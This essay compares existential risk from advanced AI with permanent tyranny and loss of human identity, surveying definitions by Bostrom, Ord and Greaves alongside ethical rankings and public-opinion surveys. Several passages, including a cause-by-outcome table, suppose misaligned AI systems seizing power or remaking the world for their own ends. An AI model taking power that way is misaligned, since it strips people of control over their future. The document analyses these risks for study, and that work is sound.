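# Existential risk from advanced AI compared with authoritarian misuse and other catastrophic harms

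## The harms being compared and what could cause them

Existential risk from advanced artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems much more capable than today's could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Philosophers have written about this risk for more than two decades, but there are also other fears about AI. Rulers could use it to oppress a population that can no longer resist, and terrorists could use it to build weapons. AI could also change how people live, work and think so thoroughly that they lose much of what makes a life human. Analysts disagree about which of these dangers to group under one name. The disagreement matters in practice because a measure that guards against one danger may do nothing about another, or may make it worse.

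Comparing these dangers requires describing both what humanity would lose and how the loss would come about. Humanity could lose its existence, its freedom or its character. The cause could be an AI system with aims its makers never intended, people who use AI to do harm, or competition and incentives that no single person controls. Harms and causes are easy to confuse, and some well-known lists of AI risks mix them.

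### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) applied it to any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A decade later, his *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* changed the second half to the destruction of life's potential for *desirable* development. Under both definitions, a catastrophe that humanity survives can still be existential if it does drastic and permanent damage to that potential.

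"Risk" here depends on what people can know at the time. Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test as the first man-made existential risk, because some people then worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but the test still qualifies for Bostrom because there was some probability of disaster on the evidence available then.

The philosopher Toby Ord more briefly defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides these catastrophes by the kind of future humanity gets stuck in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world where civilisation survives in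 a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). Other philosophers have since refined the wording, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys the options.

Global catastrophic risk is a wider and looser category than existential risk. It covers serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity can recover, so it includes every existential risk, but most global catastrophic risks are not existential. Definitions differ on how large the harm must be. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets the threshold at roughly several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), sets it at roughly a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people. Chin counts deaths while Grey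 and Segerie count people affected, but a disaster could still meet the first threshold and fall far short of the second. Grey and Segerie also use "catastrophic" only for harms from which humanity recovers, whereas Chin treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones.

Bostrom draws the line at recovery because of the number of future lives at stake. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the chance of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then saves 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as a programme that saves a million people for certain. Bostrom makes the same point with a thought experiment from Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit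 thought most people see the larger gap between the first and the second, but he saw it between the second and the third, because only the third ends human history.

The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends entirely on premises that Bostrom states openly. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that their value adds up, and that a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. A reader who thinks we owe nothing to people who may never be born will see a much smaller gap between a recoverable disaster and extinction. Bostrom needs these premises to justify the priority he gives to existential risk, though not to define it.

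### Scope and severity

Bostrom measured risks in 2002 by their scope (how many people are in danger), their intensity (how badly each of them would suffer) and their probability. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be "endurable" or "terminal", which gives six categories of risk. A terminal outcome kills its victims or permanently cripples them in ways that radically reduce their chance of living as they wish to. Bostrom's examples include a lifetime prison sentence and permanent enslavement. Bostrom defines existential risks as those that are both global and terminal.

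The later, finer version of the grid has five levels of scope, the last two being "trans-generational" (many generations) and "pan-generational" (all or almost all future generations). Severity has three grades: imperceptible, endurable and crushing, where crushing means death or a permanent, drastic fall in quality of life. In this version, an existential risk is one that is pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity.

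The later grid adds detail, and it also moves permanence from one axis to the other. In 2002, a worldwide disaster counted as endurable if humanity could recover from it, however dreadful it was for those who lived through it. In the later grid, severity describes what happens to the people affected, and scope includes how long the effects last. Four events show the difference.

A massacre that wipes out the people of one region is local in scope and terminal in intensity. Bostrom gives genocide as his example of this category. A pandemic that kills tens of millions and then subsides is global and endurable, because the population as a whole recovers. Extinction is existential on both grids.

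A century of dictatorship is harder to classify. Inside a single country, it is a local risk. If the regime rules the world and then falls, it is global and endurable on the 2002 grid, by the reasoning Bostrom applied to a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade. He considered such a Reich extremely horrible, and terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups, but thought humanity could eventually recover from it. On the later grid, the same century could well count as crushing, because many people would be born and die under the regime. It would still fall short of existential risk, because later generations would be free. Bostrom labels this kind of case "ephemeral global tyranny" in his later diagram and places it outside the existential box, which would include a tyranny only if it never ended.

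*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, attacks the grid for making genocide a lesser matter by definition because it is supposedly confined to one kind of human life. Bostrom did write that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable or minor. But the same paper says that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst disasters of the past are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", and the later one holds that existential risks are more serious than any others of equal probability. The grid therefore ranks harms as well as describing them. Someone who rejects the ranking can still use the grid to describe how far a harm reaches and whether it ends.

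The grid also doesn't rank events within the existential box, which includes both extinction and endless tyranny. Bostrom calls the forms of existential catastrophe other than extinction "of comparable seriousness" to it. In a footnote to the working-paper version (Bostrom 2012), he allows for a further grade of severity, "hellish", for states that are much worse than death according to some theories of value, but he doesn't explore the possibility.

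### Three outcomes

The three outcomes being compared are extinction, political oppression and the loss of human identity. Each fits the standard definitions slightly differently.

Human extinction means the death of all members of *Homo sapiens*. It seems the clearest case of an existential catastrophe, but the two are not identical, because Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include machines. LessWrong's *Existential risk*, an encyclopedia entry on an online forum where much of this debate takes place, quotes a statement from Bostrom's former institute at Oxford that humans merging with intelligent machines, or giving way to them, would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, though it might be one if the new beings' lives were far worse than human lives. Ord's "humanity" also isn't meant to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*.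 Many people would call the death of every human a catastrophe whatever came afterwards, and they mean something narrower by "humanity" than Bostrom does.

The category of harm that political oppression belongs to depends on whether it is temporary or permanent. Permanent tyranny is oppressive rule over all or most of humanity that its subjects and rivals can never end. Grey and Segerie list AI surveillance that gives a regime control over hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophic risk, and a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential one. The two regimes might treat their subjects the same way, so the distinction rests on a prediction about whether the second could ever fall, which is hard to check.

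The loss of human identity covers futures in which something replaces humans, alters them beyond recognition, or takes away the agency and purpose that people believe define them. This outcome fits Bostrom's framework least well. Bostrom argues that if people used technology to change themselves into a different species, the result need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, and that permanently banning any such change could itself be the catastrophe. Grey and Segerie describe a milder version, which they call "ikigai risk" after a Japanese word for a life's purpose. In that scenario people are safe and well off, but AI outperforms them at every task that used to give their lives meaning. Grey and Segerie discuss this risk in an optional note, apart from their main scale of severity. It has no obvious place on that scale, since nobody dies, nobody rules by force, and the victims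 might not agree that they have lost anything.

### Outcomes and causes

Each of these outcomes has more than one possible cause. For extinction, Bostrom's 2002 list of "bangs", or sudden disasters that end intelligent life on Earth, includes a superintelligent machine with badly chosen goals, a virus engineered by a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic", and an arms race in microscopic self-replicating weapons that ends in war. The first is a case of misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The second is misuse, where people do harm on purpose. The third is structural, because the rivalry between the sides produces the disaster even though each side may act sensibly from its own point of view.

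The table gives a scenario, not a forecast, for each combination of the three causes and three outcomes. The extinction row follows Bostrom, with AI added as a tool in the second and third cells. The other rows adapt examples from Grey and Segerie and from the LessWrong entry.

| | Misalignment | Misuse | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction** | An AI system with a mathematical problem to solve turns the whole solar system into a computer | A terrorist uses AI to design and release a virus that spreads unnoticed and kills almost everyone | States race to build AI-designed weapons until a crisis sets off a war that nobody survives |
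| **Political oppression** | AI systems take power for ends of their own, and people live on without any say | A government uses AI surveillance to control its population | AI capability gathers in a few hands without anyone planning it, until nobody else can contest their decisions |
| **Loss of human identity** | An AI built to be benevolent misreads human values and reshapes people to fit its mistake | A human mind running on a computer, with superhuman abilities, imposes its own values on everyone else | AI outperforms people at every task that gave their lives purpose |

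Two cells contradict common assumptions. Misuse could kill everyone, although discussions of it often focus on surveillance and propaganda, and misaligned AI could leave people alive but powerless. The word "political" fits the middle row's first cell only loosely, because the rulers there are not human, but the people under them would still have lost their freedom.

The columns overlap. Bostrom noted that good engineering could in principle make a fatal accident with self-replicating machines extremely improbable. But if armies adopt the technology under pressure from rivals, they may accept dangers that no engineer would choose, much as nuclear powers keep large arsenals on alert. An accident would then have a structural cause. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that their own categories overlap too, and cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit cleanly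 into any single category.

It is useful to sort harms both by cause and by severity. Grey and Segerie sort by cause to find where someone could intervene, for example with better training methods for misalignment or access controls for misuse. They sort by severity to decide what deserves limited resources first. Causes alone can't settle those priorities, because a danger that comes from misuse could threaten one bank or the whole human species.

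### How published classifications divide the field

Most published classifications of AI risk sort by cause. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed four categories of catastrophic risk: malicious use, AI race (competition between developers), organizational risks (failings inside organisations) and rogue AIs. Google DeepMind used a different four in 2025: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Chin summarises both schemes. Malicious use is close to misuse, and rogue AIs are close to misalignment, but the remaining categories differ. Neither scheme has a heading for extinction, tyranny or the loss of human identity, so any of the three could appear under several headings.

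Chin finds the choice of categories across this literature "fairly subjective" and instead describes each risk along seven dimensions. These include whether anyone intends the harm, whether a human or an AI causes it, and whether it arises from one system or from many interacting. For instance, an attack with an AI-assisted biological weapon is intentional, caused by a human, and the work of a single agent. This approach describes more fully how a harm comes about, but it doesn't measure how much humanity would lose.

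Bostrom and Ord classify existential risks by outcome. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed three classes besides "bangs", defined by what became of humanity's potential: "crunches", in which human life goes on but can never develop further; "shrieks", in which it develops into only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable; and "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation gradually loses the things that people value. In the later paper, he renamed the classes and changed their boundaries, so that they became human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Both papers mention causes only as examples within a class.

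The CeSIA survey classifies risks separately by cause and by severity. Grey and Segerie divide the causes into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, their term for harms that emerge as AI becomes part of larger social systems. Their severity scale runs from individual and local harm through catastrophic to existential risk, with extinction and unremovable totalitarianism both in the top grade. Of the recent classifications, this is the closest to the table above, though the severity scale measures how bad an outcome is more than what kind of outcome it is.

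Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, mixes the two principles in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on AI's dangers published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). The essay presents the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage for the species. Amodei draws his list of dangers from a thought experiment in which a country appears with 50 million inhabitants, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as anyone else. He then considers what another state's national security adviser should worry about. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO worries humanity may not be mature enough for advanced AI*, the answers include "autonomy risks", "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power".

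The first of these covers danger from the AI's own conduct. The other two cover human misuse and differ in what the misusers want. Amodei thus lists the seizure of power separately, while DeepMind's scheme puts all misuse under one heading. Amodei's essay also has a category of "indirect effects", for which Infinity Compliance's *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry* reports two examples: attempts to make people more intelligent that leave them unstable and hungry for power, and "uploads", human minds copied into computers. Both belong with the loss of human identity, and either could happen without a malicious actor or a disobedient machine.

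Amodei classifies the seizure of concentrated power as a form of misuse, which implies a culprit whom others might stop. Grey and Segerie classify power concentration as a systemic risk, which they define as a threat that no single actor intended. A coup carried out with AI's help fits the first description, and a market that gradually comes under the control of two or three companies fits the second. Ordinary people could end up equally powerless in either case, but the laws that might have protected them would be quite different.

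## Why many analysts count permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe

Ord, Bostrom, and Grey and Segerie all put permanent tyranny in the same class as human extinction because of how each would affect the rest of the future. They do so even though billions of people could still live and raise children under a tyranny.

1. Extinction would be terrible mostly because of the future it would prevent. The deaths of everyone now alive would be an immense loss, but a small one beside all the lives that could have followed.
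2. A worldwide tyranny that never ended would also prevent most of what could have made that future good.
3. Two events that destroy about as much value as each other belong in the same category, even if people survive only one of them.

Analysts usually support the claim about extinction with Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, adds the empirical premise that the future of human-originating civilisation holds, in expectation, a vast number of sentient beings. "In expectation" means on average across the possible futures, weighted by their probability, so the premise can be true even if an early end is quite likely.

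The claim about tyranny depends heavily on the tyranny being permanent. A tyranny that lasts a thousand years takes up one millionth of a billion-year future, so on this way of counting it would barely reduce the total value unless its effects outlasted it. The claim also depends on how the regime treats people. Greaves, citing the economist Bryan Caplan, has in mind a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in very poor conditions. A permanent regime that banned elections but otherwise left people alone would destroy much less value.

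Few people in this debate think human survival alone is enough to avoid an existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine a misaligned AI that takes all power from humanity and builds a nearly worthless future, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans have conserved giant pandas. They count both this and a global totalitarian regime that the world never escapes as existential catastrophes.

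### Four ways to define the catastrophe

Greaves sorts the possible definitions of existential catastrophe by what they measure: extinction, the value humanity actually loses, the expected value it loses, or the potential it loses. All four have problems, many of which arise in cases of tyranny.

Extinction is the simplest thing to measure. Greaves counts only premature extinction, because humanity will die out eventually anyway, if only when the universe runs down. Like Bostrom, she allows for successors to *Homo sapiens*, though she requires them to be sentient as well as intelligent. This definition is fairly clear, but it leaves out every disaster that people survive, including permanent tyranny, a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, and climate change that permanently cuts the number of people Earth can support. Greaves therefore defines an existential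 catastrophe as, roughly, any event that is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse.

The approach based on actual losses defines an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. That value is whatever would be lost if humanity died out painlessly today. Nobody can apply this definition with confidence at the time of the event. Suppose an AI-backed regime takes over the world and looks very likely to last forever, but falls after thirty years. Under this definition, the takeover was never an existential catastrophe, however reasonable it was to fear one.

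The same definition can count a trivial act as an existential catastrophe. Helping a stranger across the road, for example, could change who is later born, and one of those people might found a permanent dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds this result a little strange but not fatal to the definition, because nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship and walking past the stranger might just as easily have led to disaster. Counting only the harm in the event itself would avoid the result, but it would also exclude extinction and tyranny, since most of the value they destroy would have come later.

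Expected value deals with the uncertainty directly. To find it, one multiplies the value of each possible future by its probability and adds up the results. Write E for the expected value of humanity's future before an event, E(C) for its expected value given the event, and E(X) for its expected value if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. The event is an existential catastrophe when

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

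where α is some large fraction. Greaves says that α could be 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable. She regards the vagueness as a virtue because the concept itself is vague.

This approach raises the question of whose probabilities to use, and Greaves tests the options with an example. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement forms. AI technology has already made the regime impossible to remove, but only its inner circle knows this until everyone finds out years later. If E(C) means what people should expect on *learning* of an event, then the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe, because it sharply lowers reasonable hopes for the future. Greaves would rather say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover and that people found out later. She prefers to ask what would follow if the event took place, while holding its past causes fixed.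 On this reading, the discovery is not an existential catastrophe, because finding out that the regime is permanent does not make it permanent.

The repair seems to leave a gap at the start of the story. On the day of the takeover, the population has good reason to think that the regime will fall, so on its evidence the takeover has done rather little damage to the future, unless people assess the event as a takeover *by a regime that cannot fall*. Greaves also considers a version based on objective chances rather than evidence. President Kennedy was talking about this kind of chance when he put the odds of all-out war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. This version handles the story better, because the chance of escape was close to zero from the moment the regime took over, whatever anyone believed. Greaves leans against it because it is unclear which science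 or everyday theory should supply the chances, though she allows that others might reasonably prefer it.

Most writers, including Bostrom and Ord, describe existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential. If potential means the best future that is still possible, a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling has destroyed none of it. Greaves thinks the takeover should still count as an existential catastrophe because the chance of recovery is so small. Taken strictly, this definition of potential would not even count extinction as a catastrophe, since an extremely unlikely quantum fluctuation could in principle bring everyone back. Another definition takes potential to be how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. This definition excludes many tyrannies by assumption, because the fear is largely that humanity would not follow that course. Greaves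 concludes that a definition of potential that properly accounts for probabilities is equivalent to one in terms of expected value.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let painless extinction today be worth 0, a good future 100, and a permanent worldwide tyranny 5. Before the takeover, a good future is certain. Then a new regime seizes the world, with a 60% chance of proving permanent. If it falls, the good future goes ahead, and to keep things simple the example ignores what people suffer in the meantime. The expected value of the future on the day of the takeover is

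0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 100 = 43.

The expected loss is 57, but the actual loss will be 95 if the regime lasts and roughly zero if it falls. The table shows how each definition classifies this case.

| What the definition measures | Loss | Is the takeover an existential catastrophe on the day? | If the regime later falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | None, since people survive | No | No |
| Value lost in fact | 95 or roughly 0 | Nobody knows; there is a 60% chance that it is | It never was |
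| Expected value, with a 50% threshold | 57 | Yes | It was, and humanity then had a great stroke of luck |
| Expected value, with a 90% threshold | 57 | No | No |
| Potential, as the best future still possible | 0 | No | No |

With these values, the two rows for expected value show that a takeover passes the 50% threshold if its chance of being permanent is above about 53%, and the 90% threshold only if that chance is above about 95%. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact about the regime, and on how bad it is, and still disagree about whether to call it an existential catastrophe. Greaves's dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling has an expected value of about 6, so it qualifies on either threshold.

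Greaves calls the "stroke of luck" in the table an "existential eucatastrophe", a term from Ord and the philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt for an event that raises the expected value of the future about as much as an existential catastrophe lowers it. On the account based on expected value, people who fought the regime on the first day were resisting an existential catastrophe, even if it turned out to be temporary, whereas on the account based on actual losses they were resisting something that might have been one. Their reasons for fighting are the same either way, because they faced a 60% chance of losing nearly everything on both accounts.

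A tyranny that becomes permanent in stages creates a different difficulty. Suppose that, some years after the takeover, the regime completes a system of control that makes its fall impossible. The future's expected value drops from 43 to 5, a loss of 88% of what was left. With a 90% threshold, neither the takeover nor the completed system is an existential catastrophe, although together they have destroyed 95% of the future's value. An analyst who assesses one event at a time may therefore never see a reason to warn of an existential catastrophe. Greaves's version based on objective chances can avoid this problem because it compares two dates, and an analyst can choose dates far enough apart to cover both events.

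A permanent tyranny can also seem to stop counting as an existential catastrophe once everyone has known for years that it is permanent, because its existence no longer lowers anyone's expectations for the future. Greaves proposes judging such a regime by the probabilities that held before it took power.

### Whether extinction or permanent tyranny is worse

Giving permanent tyranny a score of 5 implies that a world under the regime is slightly better than a world with nobody in it. This is a moral judgment that not every ethical theory supports.

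A total view of population ethics measures a world by adding up the lifetime well-being of everyone who ever lives in it. If most people under the tyranny have lives worth living, though much worse than they could have been, the total is positive and extinction is worse. If most lives contain more misery than good, the total is negative and each further generation lowers it, so extinction would be better than the regime lasting.

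Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Greaves says it is less clear what such views imply about extinction. On the simplest version, only people who are already alive count. A disaster that kills them all is then probably worse than most tyrannies, because most people would rather live under a bad government than die. But if humanity died out because people stopped having children, everyone now alive could live out a normal life, and they might well prefer that to life under a tyranny.

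Permanence also matters much less on this simple version. After a century or so, everyone alive at the takeover would be dead, so a tyranny that lasted a hundred years would be about as bad as one that never ended. Someone who holds this version can still condemn tyranny strongly, but has no reason to treat permanent tyranny as a special category. Other person-affecting views count the misery of people born later, but don't consider it a loss if happy people are never born. On those views, an endless and cruel tyranny could easily be worse than extinction.

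Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering more often judge extinction to be less bad than permanent tyranny. Extinction would prevent future human suffering, and these views give less weight to the happiness it would also prevent. People might suffer terribly as they died, but a permanent tyranny would cause suffering for as long as it lasted.

| Ethical view | If most lives under the tyranny are worth living | If most lives under it are worse than no life at all |
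|---|---|---|
| Total view | Extinction is worse | Tyranny is worse |
| Person-affecting view that counts only people already alive | Extinction is worse if it kills them; tyranny is probably worse if humanity dies out through childlessness | Tyranny is worse |
| Strong priority to reducing suffering | Tyranny is probably worse | Tyranny is much worse |

So the ranking can reverse when the ethical theory changes, and on the total view it can reverse when only the facts about the regime change. Greaves expects many people who think extinction is not very bad to think that permanent tyranny is. She includes people who think humans harm other animals so much that early human extinction would be an improvement. Such people need a different benchmark for existential catastrophe, because "about as bad as extinction" is a low bar for them. For someone worried about the harm to animals, Greaves suggests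 measuring the catastrophe only by the value of the human lives lost.

A person can therefore count permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe because of how bad oppression is, without relying on the argument at the start of this section, which begins from how bad extinction is.

### Futures with vast suffering

Some possible futures are so much worse than extinction that a few writers treat them as a separate danger. They call the possibility of suffering on an astronomical scale an "s-risk", short for suffering risk. A permanent tyranny could cause suffering on that scale, though many would fall far short of it. Other things could cause it too, such as an economy that runs on huge numbers of suffering animals or digital minds.

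MacAskill and Assadi use a future of this kind to ask whether there is a limit to how bad things can get. In what they call "Common-sense Infernotopia", all the solar system's resources support an enormous number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating pain. A decision-maker can accept this future or take a gamble that will either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering begins or produce a hell with ten times as many victims. If the larger hell is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only when the probability of that hell is below one in ten. MacAskill and Assadi find it plausible that a hell can always get worse by growing, even though a wonderful society of a hundred billion people may not get ten times better by becoming ten times larger.

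MacAskill and Assadi cite an estimate that a civilisation from Earth could in principle reach roughly 10²² star systems. If goodness has a ceiling, badness has no floor, and one happy solar system is already close to the ceiling, then turning all those systems into hells would be more than 10²² times as bad as the happy outcome is good. A more than minuscule chance of such a universe would make humanity's survival worse than extinction in expectation, and promoting extinction might be one of the best things to do. MacAskill and Assadi present this as an awkward result for anyone who believes in the ceiling and also wants to protect humanity from existential catastrophe, not as a recommendation.

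A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a paper summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that futures full of miserable lives are at all likely. The commenter argues that if a life is bad when the person living it would rather die, few people will go on living bad lives as long as they are able to end them. The commenter makes an exception for suffering that someone deliberately creates to threaten people who care about the victims. The argument depends on people being able to end their lives. A totalitarian regime could take that ability away, and animals and digital minds might never have it.

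Greaves describes a further case, which she calls unrealistic, to separate the amount of suffering from its permanence. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people in this century and tortures them all for their whole lives. They outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200, but they have no descendants, the sadist dies, and the world returns to normal. In terms of expected value, this could be as great a loss as extinction. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions exclude it because both require permanent damage. Greaves thinks requiring permanence can be useful, since the realistic dangers all involve lasting harm, but it means that "existential" describes how harm is spread over time as well as how much there is. An analyst concerned mainly with suffering may have little use for the term, because it doesn't distinguish between permanent tyrannies that differ greatly in how bad they are.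 In the example above, where a good future scores 100, such a tyranny could score 5 or minus a million.

### Whose values the definition contains

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the leading definitions of existential risk assume a moral outlook that few people share. They call it the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three beliefs in it. Transhumanism is the view that enhanced or digital forms of life beyond the human have value. Total utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being. Strong longtermism, as they describe it, is the view that in some situations people may have a duty to choose whatever is likely to be best for the very long run.

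Cremer and Kemp's best example is technological stagnation. Under Bostrom's later definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity, the stage at which it has close to the greatest possible control over nature. A world in which people live sustainably and as equals for the next billion years, without major new technology, therefore counts as an existential catastrophe, as does a nuclear war that kills everyone soon. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would think it wrong to class the two together. To show how unrepresentative the outlook behind the definition is, they cite a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Another survey, of 760 members of a transhumanist association in 2007, found that 90% were men.

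Ord's definition doesn't specify any particular good future. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then reflect at length on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp think he has the order wrong, because people can't tell whether they are safe from the destruction of their potential until they know what that potential is. The same difficulty applies to tyranny, because people can't judge a regime to be a dystopia without first deciding what a good society needs.

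Supporters of the broad category can reply that permanent tyranny is a far less controversial example than stagnation. In the revised version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) come close to saying so. They propose studying the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of different kinds of society. They suggest starting the ethical work with the easier task of specifying dystopias that most value theories would reject. That list would surely include a regime that tortures and starves its subjects for ever, but it might not include one that keeps them safe, prosperous and obedient.

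Scholars also disagree about how much the argument depends on utilitarianism. MacAskill and Assadi say that a wide variety of moral views support strong longtermism, and Greaves's formula works with any measure of value that allows averaging. Cremer and Kemp answer that other moral theories give people reasons to worry about extinction, but so far only weak reasons to think that most of what matters lies in the distant future. Their objection applies to the claim that tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction because of the future it forecloses, since that claim requires placing a high value on that future. People can still believe that permanent tyranny is one of the worst things that could happen without valuing the future so highly.

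Greaves doubts that purely descriptive definitions would help. People with different values could agree on which events count as existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they are, or agree on how bad an existential catastrophe is but disagree about which events count. She sees no clear advantage in either. Still, Cremer and Kemp's separation would make it harder to confuse an estimate of all existential risk with an estimate of extinction risk, an error they say journalists have repeatedly made with Ord's figure of one in six.

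### How lay people judge extinction

Cremer and Kemp also ask for more evidence about what the public thinks. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, turned Parfit's thought experiment into a survey. They asked 1,251 people in Britain to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. Most people ranked no catastrophe best and everyone's death worst, as expected. The researchers then asked these people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. Anyone who chose the second difference was treating extinction as uniquely bad.

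Each participant saw one of five versions. A plain version gave only the outcomes. In another the victims were zebras, and in a third they were people who became infertile instead of dying. In the fourth, the researchers reminded participants to think about long-term consequences and pointed out that survivors could recover and go on to a long future. In the fifth, they told participants that any survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future that was better than today "in every conceivable way". The researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans, and ran two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

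| Version | British sample | US sample | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

All the differences from the plain version in the British and US samples were statistically significant except the one for infertility in the United States, which narrowly missed significance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. They found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and suggest that careful thought may lead others to the same view. That is possible, but the reminder included the main premise of Parfit's argument as well as prompting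 people to think, and half of the British participants and most of the Americans who read it still did not find extinction uniquely bad.

The promise of a wonderful future made the biggest difference, though few people seem to expect one. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78% thought human extinction would be bad, but the average participant expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

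Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within a century would be bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. So people do care about the future when prompted to think about it. But when Americans ranked eight social issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

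Coleman and colleagues also tried to change those priorities. In one experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a threat to a city of a million people. Those participants would make preventing extinction society's top priority at a median extinction probability of 9.5%, compared with 20% for the others. But considering the city first had no detectable effect on how participants ranked extinction against other issues. A short course in expected value reasoning also had no detectable effect on priorities. Greaves's preferred definition depends on expected value, and these participants do not seem to have set their priorities by expected value, though the researchers note that some may already have been doing so roughly.

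Neither team asked about tyranny, so their results can't show whether the public would put a permanent dictatorship in the same class as extinction. They do suggest that the argument from lost future value would persuade fewer people than its supporters might hope. Someone who thinks mainly of the people who die would probably judge a bloodless takeover to be much less bad than a war that killed most of humanity, regardless of how either affected the distant future.

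### Harms that fall short of the category

MacAskill and Assadi accept that permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe, but they object to how Bostrom's Maxipok principle treats harms that fall short of one. Under Maxipok, people who want to do the most good for the world should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, small terrorist groups can build biological weapons that would kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Forming one would reduce the risk of extinction from such an attack this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%.

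MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of any choice into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids it, with the subscript *b* for the status quo and *x* for the new choice. The total effect is

(P*x* − P*b*) × K*b* + P*x* × (K*x* − K*b*).

The first term measures the change in existential risk, and the second measures the change in how good a surviving future is. If a surviving future is worth 100 without the world government and 95 with it, the government's net effect is 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4. Someone following maxipok would count only the gain of 1 and choose the world government, although the world would be better off without it.

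The principle would be safe if nearly all futures were either very good or nearly worthless, because then nothing important could happen in between. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that futures divide so neatly. They give the example of a dictator who rules a permanently stable world and could devote it to good, to harm, or to anything in between. Bostrom has suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation might keep improving until it was close to the best possible. But a dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. Groups could also end up with different shares of the world or of space, and some would use their shares much better than others.

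A yes-or-no label can miss the harm of a permanent tyranny that rules only part of the world. If 30% of humanity lived under one while the rest flourished, the future would be worth 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 100 = 71.5 on the invented scale. The loss of 28.5 is far too small to count as existential on either of Greaves's thresholds, but the people under that regime and all their descendants would have no more hope of freedom than if it ruled the whole planet.

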